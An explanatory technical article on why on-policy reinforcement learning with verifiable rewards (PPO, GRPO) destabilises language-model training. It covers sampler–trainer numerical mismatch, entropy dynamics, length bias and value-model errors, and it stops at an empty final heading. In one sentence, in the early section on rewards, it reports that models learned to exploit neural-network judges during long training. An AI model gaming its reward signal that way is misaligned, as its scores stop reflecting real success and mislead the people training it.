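# Training instability in on-policy reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the stability of off-policy alternatives

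## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It is partly responsible for the skill of most "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The method became widely known in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that training a model this way, without first showing it human-written solutions, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

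PPO and GRPO dominate current practice, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Both rely on mathematics that holds when the training data come from the model being trained. Real systems meet that condition only approximately, and their training runs sometimes improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse. Researchers disagree about how much of this instability comes from failing to meet the condition exactly, and about whether to restore the condition or use an algorithm that doesn't require it. The algorithms are easiest to understand through an example with one problem and one checker.

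### From a problem to a gradient

An example problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The answer is 210. The model receives the problem as its prompt and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text.

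Yang and colleagues map the standard terms of reinforcement learning onto this process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The *policy* is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over next tokens. Since each token's probability depends only on what stands before it, the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

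$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled during training.

DeepSeek required its model to put the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule-based checker could find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the checker runs test cases. The resulting score is the *reward* $R$, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added a second reward for correct formatting. It avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning problems because it had found that models learned to exploit them during long training. Since a rule-based checker evaluates only the final answer, a rollout that reaches the correct answer of 210 through two errors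 that cancel out earns 1, while a derivation that is correct until a slip in the last line earns 0.

Training should raise the expected reward, that is, the average of $R$ over everything the policy might write, weighted by how likely it is to write it:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

This looks awkward to optimise, because the checker is an ordinary program and nobody can differentiate it. But the weights appear only in the probabilities. The reward for a given text stays the same whatever the weights are, so it passes through the derivative as a constant. The remaining step uses the calculus identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

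$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This gradient is the basis of the REINFORCE algorithms, which *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced for small neural networks. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so a few samples give an estimate of it. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the *score*, the direction in which to move the weights to make the response $y$ more likely. It is the sum of the scores of the individual tokens. When correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every correct rollout, and the incorrect ones contribute nothing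 to the update.

### Why the average score is zero, and when it is not

One property of the score does a great deal of work in what follows. Averaged over the policy's own rollouts, it vanishes:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

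Probabilities sum to one, so making one response more likely must make others less likely. As a result, the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities cancel when each is weighted by its response's probability. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) illustrates this with an environment that gives every response a reward of 1. The expected gradient is zero because there is nothing to learn. A finite batch still changes the weights, but in no consistent direction.

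Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because it only subtracts $b$ times the average score, which is zero. A well-chosen baseline does make the estimate much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*, and it measures how much better a rollout did than expected. Wrong answers now have negative advantages, so the update lowers their probability, whereas plain REINFORCE ignored them.

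The scores cancel only if the samples are drawn with the same probabilities that appear in the logarithm. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and a single weight sets the probability $p$ of A through the logistic function. The score of A is then $1-p$, and that of B is $-p$. If the samples come from the same model, A is drawn with probability $p$ and the average score is $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$. If they come from a slightly different model that picks A with probability $q$, the average is $q(1-p)-(1-q)p$, which simplifies to $q-p$. With $p$ at 0.50 and $q$ at 0.51, giving every sample a reward of 1 produces an average push of 0.01 towards A, although A is no better than B. One such push is negligible, but whether many of them add up to a serious problem is disputed.

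### PPO and its clipping rule

Strictly speaking, REINFORCE should use each batch of rollouts for only one update, because the update changes the policy that generated them. Sampling new rollouts takes a lot of compute, so taking several gradient steps on each batch would be more efficient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this with the ordinary policy gradient often led to destructively large changes in the policy. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also takes several steps on each batch but limits these changes.

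It needs a measure of how far the policy has moved since the batch began. For each token PPO computes an *importance ratio*:

$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the probability under the policy as it stood before the first update on this batch. If a token had probability 0.30 then and has 0.33 now, its ratio is 1.1. Multiplying by such ratios is the classical way of making old samples stand in for new ones: a token that the current policy produces twice as often as the old one counts double. The product $r_tA_t$, where $A_t$ is the token's advantage, has a gradient of exactly $A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ when $r_t=1$. So on the first step PPO does what REINFORCE with a baseline would do. After that, the clipping comes into play:

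$$\mathcal J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\Big(r_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. A common choice is $\varepsilon=0.2$. When the minimum selects the clipped term, the expression is constant, so the token's gradient is zero. The cases below show when this happens for each sign of the advantage.

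| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: the update raises the token | gradient continues | gradient continues | gradient stops |
| Negative: the update lowers the token | gradient stops | gradient continues | gradient continues |

Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favors. A token from a good rollout that has become less likely keeps its gradient, because that gradient would raise its probability again.

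Clipping cannot limit the first update, however large the step is, because every ratio equals 1 at that point. If the update moves a ratio past the limit, the clipped gradient is zero and cannot pull the policy back. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) includes this among its criticisms of PPO and GRPO. Clipping also restricts rare tokens more tightly than common ones. *GRPO++* (Wolfe) quotes an example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, in which a token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach.

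Even so, clipping improved performance in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. The second average was negative because of one task, on which the unclipped policy ended up worse than random. The networks had only two hidden layers and were far smaller than language models.

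PPO computes advantages using a second network, the *value model* $V$, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Generalised advantage estimation combines these predictions along the response. In its simplest setting, with no discounting and a single reward at the end, it reduces to $A_t=R-V(x,y_{<t})$. If the value model predicts 0.4 and the answer turns out correct ($R=1$), the next token has an advantage of 0.6. PPO trains the value model alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

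Value models are a burden when training language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains that the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and that a reward arriving only on the last token makes it hard to learn accurate predictions for all the earlier ones. Zheng, Dang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, leave value models out of their study in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) because they found reliable ones "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain.

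### GRPO and the group baseline

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the alternative that most open reasoning models now use, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. It drops the value model. For each problem the sampler generates a group of $G$ rollouts, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose four rollouts on the addition problem end in 210, 190, 200 and 231. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2+3\times0.25^2)/4}=0.433$. The correct rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. The four advantages sum to zero. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a mistake that the correct rollout made and later fixed also gets +1.73, and correct early steps in a wrong rollout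 get −0.58.

These advantages go into an objective that is otherwise close to PPO's:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

On the first update all the ratios are 1, so if we ignore the last term, the gradient is each rollout's average token score, multiplied by +1.73 or −0.58 and averaged over the four rollouts. The optimiser adds the contributions of all the other problems in the batch and takes one step, which is one gradient update.

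The two divisions in the formulas have side effects, and many later variants remove one or both. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on problems where nearly all rollouts agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In a group of 16, a correct rollout has an advantage of 1 if eight rollouts are correct, but 3.87 if it is the only correct one. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ gives a token in a 10,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all tokens in the group instead. Two papers that report results for "GRPO" may therefore have run somewhat different algorithms.

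The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ brings in a quantity that turns up everywhere in this literature. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it grows quickly when $p$ gives substantial probability to tokens that $q$ gives almost none. In the GRPO objective, it compares the current policy with a *reference* model, usually the model from the start of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises distance from that model. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta=0.04$ and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. Wolfe notes that many reasoning runs omit the penalty because training a model to produce long chains of reasoning moves it far from its starting point anyway. KL divergence can also measure how much two copies of the model differ when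 they should agree.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a single distribution is: $H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that puts 99% on one of them has an entropy of 0.06. Training teams monitor entropy because if it falls too low, all the rollouts in a group are nearly alike and there is little left to compare, and if it climbs too high, the model may be producing gibberish. The original PPO could include a small entropy bonus.

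### Two copies of the model

In a working system, the policy runs as two programs, purely for speed. Generating a response is sequential, since each token has to wait for the one before it, but the software can process all positions of a finished response at once when it computes a gradient. Engineers have built specialised code for each job: inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang generate the rollouts, and training frameworks such as FSDP and Megatron compute the gradients. The *sampler* and the *trainer* thus hold separate copies of the same weights. Wolfe cites measurements from Olmo 3, an openly documented model, in which generation took 5 to 14 times as much compute as the policy updates.

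The sampler and trainer can give the same token different probabilities, even with the same weights. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. Marek and Ryabinin give an extreme example in four-bit arithmetic, where $(0.5+0.5)+2$ equals 3 but $0.5+(0.5+2)$ equals 2. The sampler and trainer add numbers in different orders, and sometimes at different precisions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who drew wide attention to the problem, found tokens that had a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other.

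The data can therefore differ from the current policy in two ways, and Zheng and colleagues separate them by splitting the importance ratio. Write $\mu$ for probabilities that the sampler computes and $\pi$ for those that the trainer computes:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}}$$

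The first factor, the mismatch factor, compares the two programs on the same weights. The second, the lag factor, compares new weights with old ones inside the same program. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gives it 0.48 with the same weights, and a few updates later the trainer gives it 0.54. The mismatch factor is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, the lag factor is 0.54/0.48 = 1.125, and their product is 1.08. PPO and GRPO in the forms above use only the lag factor, so their clipping rule would apply to 1.125 for this token and ignore the mismatch.

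Lag has two main sources. One is making several updates from the same batch of rollouts, which PPO was designed to allow. For *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of sampling produced 8,192 rollouts, which the trainer split at random into 16 mini-batches and used for one update each. The lag therefore grew from zero at the first mini-batch to 15 updates at the last. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round, so its lag was zero and clipping could never take effect.

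The other source is asynchronous generation, where the sampler keeps generating with older weights while the trainer updates, so that neither has to wait. This is attractive for long tasks. In agentic coding, where a model works on a software project through many steps, Marek and Ryabinin note that some episodes finish in minutes and others take days. A single response may then contain stretches from several versions of the model. Asynchronous generation also makes lag harder to separate from mismatch. Ritter and colleagues write GRPO with the trainer's previous version as the middle term, and if the sampler uses weights older than that, the first factor contains some lag as well as mismatch. The two are fully separated only when the middle term uses the sampler's own weights.

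### How small gaps compound

The derivation of REINFORCE used whole responses, and the importance ratio of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. That product can be far from 1 even when every token's ratio is close to 1. Suppose the trainer's and sampler's log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, which is a difference of about 0.1% in probability. Over 10,000 tokens, a normal length for a reasoning model, differences that all have the same sign add up to 10, which moves the response's ratio away from 1 by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the signs are random and independent, the differences mostly cancel. Their sum is typically around $0.001\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$, so the ratio differs from 1 by about 10%.

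So the size of the gaps matters less than whether they lean to one side. Some lean is likely, because the sampler chooses the tokens and more often picks those to which it gives more probability than the trainer does. This effect is trivial for gaps as small as 0.001, but it grows with the square of the gap. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports a KL divergence of about 0.001 between sampler and trainer in a run that stayed stable. If that figure is an average per token, it corresponds to typical gaps of about 0.045 and adds up to 4.1 over the experiment's full-length rollout of 4,096 tokens. The trainer would then give a typical full-length rollout only about a sixtieth of the probability that the sampler gave it.

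PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio instead of computing this product. This keeps the numbers manageable, but it is an approximation, which Zheng and colleagues show holds only while the two policies stay close.

### Two senses of "on-policy"

Data are *on-policy* when they come from the policy being updated and *off-policy* when they come from any other policy. Papers apply this definition with different strictness, so the same experiment can count as on-policy in one paper and off-policy in another. Zheng and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the numerical discrepancy between sampler and trainer, so they count a run with zero lag as on-policy. Yao and colleagues hold that this discrepancy alone makes such a run off-policy. Thinking Machines reserves "true on-policy RL" for a system whose sampler and trainer produce bitwise identical results.

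The term "on-policy" is used even more loosely for algorithms. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls PPO one of the most popular algorithms for on-policy reinforcement learning, and describes an inner loop that optimises repeatedly over each collected batch. After the first pass, the data are off-policy by any definition. PPO is still called on-policy because its derivation assumes fresh data. The clip is meant to make slightly stale data tolerable.

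From here on, *on-policy data* means data with neither lag nor mismatch. *Mismatch* means only the difference between sampler and trainer on identical weights, and a run with mismatch but no lag is a *zero-lag* run. PPO and GRPO are still called on-policy methods, whatever data they receive. Marek and Ryabinin also use "mismatch" for lag, so their results on stale data are described here in terms of lag.

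## How PPO and GRPO runs fail

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four GRPO runs that all collapsed. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using software tools. Each training step used 1,024 rollouts, 16 for each of 64 problems. Some runs put all 1,024 into a single update, so they had zero lag. Others split them into mini-batches of 256 and made four updates, the last on data three updates old. Both kinds learned steadily for a while, but then the *gradient norm*, the overall size of the gradient, exploded and the reward collapsed.

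Stale data can't have caused the zero-lag runs to fail. After the usual fixes didn't work, the team began to suspect the gap between sampler and trainer, which turned out to depend heavily on hardware. Lu (2025) summarises the measurements in *LLM-RL Training Stability*. The KL divergence between the two programs ranged from 0.0005 to 0.001 on Nvidia's H20 chips, from 0.001 to 0.01 on the L20, and from 0.01 to 1 on the A100. The failed runs used L20s. According to Lu, moving such a run to H20s and resuming from a saved checkpoint can stabilise it immediately.

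Switching chips doesn't change the weights, the problems or the algorithm, so this is good evidence that numerical differences helped cause the collapse. It isn't proof, because a restart also draws new rollouts, and a different chip may change the trainer's arithmetic as well as the sampler's.

Small numerical differences plausibly lead to huge gradients through unlikely tokens. Lu reports that the mismatch is worst on low-probability tokens, and these tokens also produce the largest gradients. The model turns a raw number for each token, its *logit*, into a probability $p$. The score of a sampled token with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats this dominance as a problem even without a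 mismatch. Tool use probably makes the problem worse, because tools return text unlike anything the model would write, and the model produces more unlikely tokens after reading it.

A rising gradient norm is therefore a warning with several possible causes. The mismatch can also have more than one cause. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with zero lag. Its accuracy on AIME problems dropped around steps 350 to 400, just as the mismatch rose sharply. When they cut the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, training became stable and the mismatch shrank. This suggests that the mismatch wasn't only rounding error, which the learning rate should hardly affect. The slower run also didn't just follow the same course at a tenth of the speed.

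Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is partly a symptom of noisy updates. The two explanations are compatible, because mismatch may distort the updates, and bad updates may move the weights to places where the two programs' outputs differ more. A mismatch curve that rises during a collapse doesn't show which came first, so experiments that remove the mismatch altogether are a better test.

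### Entropy collapse

In an entropy collapse, the model's next-token distributions sharpen until the rollouts in a group are nearly the same. Ordinary policy-gradient updates can do this without any numerical fault. Suppose the model chooses between token A, with probability 0.8, and token B, with probability 0.2. If it samples A and the advantage is +1, the update raises A's logit by $0.2\eta$ and lowers B's by the same amount, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If it samples B, the logits move four times as far, in the opposite direction. The entropy changes as follows, in multiples of $\eta$:

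| Sampled token | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (probability 0.8) | −0.089 | +0.089 |
| B (probability 0.2) | +0.355 | −0.355 |

The model samples A four times as often as B, so the effects on entropy cancel on average if the advantage doesn't depend on which token is chosen. But the tokens a pretrained model samples often are usually better than the ones it samples rarely. Positive advantages then fall mostly on A and negative ones on B, and both lower the entropy. Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning.

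PPO's clipping rule also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates this effect by studying random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn. Under the paper's stated conditions, the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it. The table suggests why. Rare tokens reach the upper limit soonest, so the upper clip mostly blocks rewards for tokens like B, and those rewards would have raised entropy. The lower clip mostly blocks penalties on the same tokens, which would have lowered it.

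DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, widened the upper clipping limit but kept the lower one tighter, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could increase more. Wolfe quotes its developers' view that a slow rise in entropy helps performance. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* later generalized this method by adjusting both limits to raise or lower entropy, which prevented entropy collapse in its experiments on mathematical problems.

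The benefit of higher entropy is less clear than it seemed in 2025. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms on the same 8,000 problems. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its final models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained with DAPO had the best single-attempt score, 77.2%, but with 64 attempts at each problem it solved fewer than the one trained with EP-GRPO (92.6% against 94.8%). Yu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between algorithms may be noise, but it is harder to attribute GTPO's scores at near-zero entropy to noise.

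Part of the explanation is that the usual entropy measurement averages over correct and wrong rollouts. In all 12 of the final models that Yu and colleagues analysed, wrong rollouts had higher entropy per token than correct ones. If correct rollouts average 0.3 and wrong ones 0.5, a model that is right 40% of the time has an average entropy of 0.42, and one that is right 80% of the time has 0.34. The average falls by about a fifth even though the entropy of each kind of rollout is unchanged.

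A falling entropy curve can thus mean that the model is making fewer mistakes, losing alternative ways to solve a problem, or both. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and found that the range of strategies had narrowed at least somewhat in every trained model with enough data to report. To tell the cases apart, a team needs to measure accuracy on held-out problems, preferably with many attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, gives the same advice from experience. Some of its low-entropy runs were improving, while accuracy zigzagged in one run with plenty of entropy.

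### Entropy growth

Entropy can also rise uncontrollably. The token distributions flatten, the sampler draws more unlikely tokens, and each one becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. The text can degenerate into gibberish, which earns no reward from the checker. Unlikely tokens also produce large gradients and large mismatch, so this failure can contribute to the one that Liu and colleagues saw.

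YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, set out to predict this growth from individual updates. For a sampled token $s$ with advantage $A$ and importance ratio $r_s$, they estimate the change in entropy as

$$\widehat{\Delta H}=-\eta\,r_sA\Big(g_s-\sum_j p_jg_j\Big),\qquad g_j=p_j\big(H(p)+\log p_j\big)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With two tokens and a ratio of 1, this gives exactly the numbers in the table above. The estimate treats each position as if it had its own private logits. In a real network, all positions share the same weights, so an update on one token also changes the probabilities elsewhere. It also ignores how the update will change future rollouts. YSS and colleagues therefore use it for the direction of the change and not for its exact size.

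The tests covered four combinations of model and task, using two 4-billion-parameter models (Qwen3 and Gemma 3), two mathematics datasets and a question-answering task that required searching. Every run made four updates per batch of rollouts, so the later updates used rollouts from an older version of the policy. The unmodified runs collapsed after roughly 160 to 600 updates, each with a sharp rise in entropy. Before the collapse, the running total of the predictions followed the measured entropy, with rank correlations from 0.76 to 0.95.

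The correlation could be a by-product of some deeper fault, so the team also intervened. One filter discarded token updates with a predicted entropy increase above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the setting. All four runs then stayed stable for as long as the team plotted them. A second, two-sided filter also discarded updates with a predicted entropy decrease larger than 0.1, and all four runs collapsed sooner than with no filter. For Gemma on MATH-500, collapse began at about step 250 with the two-sided filter and step 500 without a filter. The two-sided filter removes more of the training signal, so weaker training can't explain the one-sided filter's benefit.

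YSS and colleagues leave the learning rate out of the estimate when they filter, so the table's numbers can be compared directly with the thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2 in the two-token example, the one-sided filter discards the reward for the rare token B and keeps the other three kinds of update. The two-sided filter also discards the penalty on B, so the model learns only from A.

These experiments show that entropy growth contributes to collapse in these runs and that blocking it helps, but they don't show what started the growth. The result also depends on the threshold. On the search task, a looser limit of 0.2 only delayed collapse to about step 700. A more serious limitation is that the team picked clipping ranges because they made the runs collapse. The upper limit on the importance ratio was 10 in all four settings, against the usual 1.2, and for Gemma the lower limit stayed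 at 0.8. Based on the findings of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy*, removing most of the upper clip while keeping the lower one is likely to raise entropy, so runs with ordinary clipping may fail differently.

YSS and colleagues also state that controlling policy mismatch, which includes both lag and numerical differences, does not consistently prevent collapse. They take this premise from earlier work in which tighter clipping did not always make training more stable. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar on Qwen3-8B-Base, where adding PPO's clip to token-level importance weights widened the gap between sampler and trainer and lowered the AIME score. They point to the clip's one-sided design. If numerical error gives a token from a wrong answer a ratio of 900, the clip leaves its gradient in place, multiplied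 by 900. This is decent evidence that clipping does not reliably control mismatch. Mismatch may still be harmful, and YSS and colleagues report no run without it.

*TreeAdv* (2026) reports three GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B that all ended with the model writing "wait" more than 100 times in a response while generation became very slow. A model repeating one word probably has low entropy at those positions, so a monitor that checks only for rising entropy could miss this failure.

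### Groups that give no gradient

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all the rewards in its group are identical. If the rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this happens to a group of 16 with probability $p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$, which is nearly zero at a success rate of 50%, 19% at 90%, and 85% at 99%. Of the 64 problems in one of Liu and colleagues' batches, about 52 would still contribute to the gradient at a 90% success rate, and about 10 at 99%. The batch takes as much compute to generate, but its gradient is noisier because it comes from far fewer problems.

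DAPO uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards uniform groups and keeps generating until the batch is full of mixed ones. Other developers filter the problems before training. Wolfe notes that the Olmo 3 team removed those that were too easy or too hard. Filtering keeps the batch useful, but it doesn't guarantee stability. The Qwen3-4B run by Zhang and colleagues collapsed even though they also discarded uniform groups.

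Uniform groups seem to explain why a run fails to recover better than they explain why its score drops. Yu and colleagues recorded a collapse without recovery in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, which protects entropy by blocking updates on a small set of tokens whose probability and advantage are both unusually high or both unusually low. At step 3,600 the model still solved 60.8% of MATH500, but 400 steps later it solved only 0.2%, and its score never recovered. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The model had stopped finishing its answers, and the checker scores unfinished answers as wrong, so the model may not have forgotten any mathematics.

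Once nearly every rollout fails, most groups contain only zero rewards and give the algorithm no signal to recover. Dynamic sampling would also struggle. If the model succeeded on 0.2% of its attempts at training problems, only about one in 63 groups of eight would contain a correct answer. The fraction of uniform groups is still worth logging if all-correct and all-wrong groups are counted separately. A rise in all-correct groups means that the problems have become too easy, while a rise in all-wrong groups may mean that the run can no longer recover.

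### Length and standard-deviation bias

GRPO divides by the length of each response and by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and these divisions cause problems that develop more slowly. The REINFORCE gradient for a response is its advantage times the sum of its token scores, so when GRPO divides by length, the update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. Dividing by length reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. It also favors brevity among correct answers, because each token of a short one is reinforced more strongly. Wolfe lists excessive length, especially in incorrect answers, among the known problems of the original algorithm.

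Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. For a large group, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the average update follows

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

instead of $\nabla_\theta p$. Both $p$ and $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ increase with the success rate, so on any single problem they agree about which way is up. They differ in how they trade one problem against another. The gradient for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a multiplier of 10, against 2 for a problem that it solves half the time. That may be welcome if the rare success came from sound reasoning. If it was a lucky guess, the algorithm magnifies the luck.

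Another 2025 variant, Dr. GRPO, removed both divisions. DAPO kept the division by the standard deviation but averaged the loss over all tokens instead of within each response first. These changes correct a bias, but they don't remove the noise that comes with long responses, and they give long responses more weight in the total. They also don't prevent collapse. The runs that failed in the study by YSS and colleagues used DAPO, although with those unusually wide clipping limits.

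Response length is still a useful early warning. In Zhang and colleagues' run, it surged at around step 100, a few hundred steps before accuracy fell. They attribute the later decline to the noisier gradients of long responses, and used the surge to decide when to start lowering the learning rate. In their tests, starting at step 204 worked best. Starting at step 125 kept the run stable but lowered its peak accuracy, and waiting until step 250 was too late to stabilize it. A surge in length could mean that the model is reasoning at greater depth, rambling in wrong answers because of the length bias, or losing the ability to stop. Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately would help distinguish these causes.

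### Value-model errors in PPO

PPO can fail in a way that GRPO cannot, because GRPO has no value model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with standard PPO to write long chains of thought for mathematics. Its performance on AIME fell from the start of training, and its responses became much shorter. The checker did not give shorter responses higher rewards, so the researchers examined the advantages.

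They had followed the common practice of starting the value model from a *reward model*, a network trained to score finished responses. Such a network tends to give low scores to unfinished ones, so its predictions drift upwards as a response goes on, even if nothing has improved. Generalised advantage estimation turns this drift into a bias. Its general form adds up all the later changes in predicted value, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each token:

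$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\big(R_{t+l}+V_{t+l+1}-V_{t+l}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response, $V_t$ is the predicted value at token $t$, and $R_t$ is zero except at the end. If the predicted value rises by 0.001 per token and $\lambda$ is 0.95, a token far from the end has a false advantage of about 0.02, while one at the very end has only 0.001. Because early tokens look better than late ones, the model learns to write shorter responses.

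The same $\lambda$ also limits how much the value model learns from the final reward. The reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. At 1,000 places the weight is effectively zero, so the value model learns about early tokens only from its own predictions for later tokens, which may be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues fixed PPO in two ways. They trained the value model on rollouts from a frozen policy before training the policy, and they set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value model while keeping it below 1 for the policy. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8%, and PPO with both fixes 41.9%. Pretraining the value model without the separate $\lambda$ settings gave 29.4%. Pretraining for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150. After pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

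This failure is easier to diagnose than the others. It begins immediately, without the long period of improvement that preceded the collapses in GRPO, and responses get shorter instead of longer. A plot of average advantage against token position can then show the bias. Neither lag nor mismatch is needed to explain the failure.

### Competing explanations for tool-use collapse

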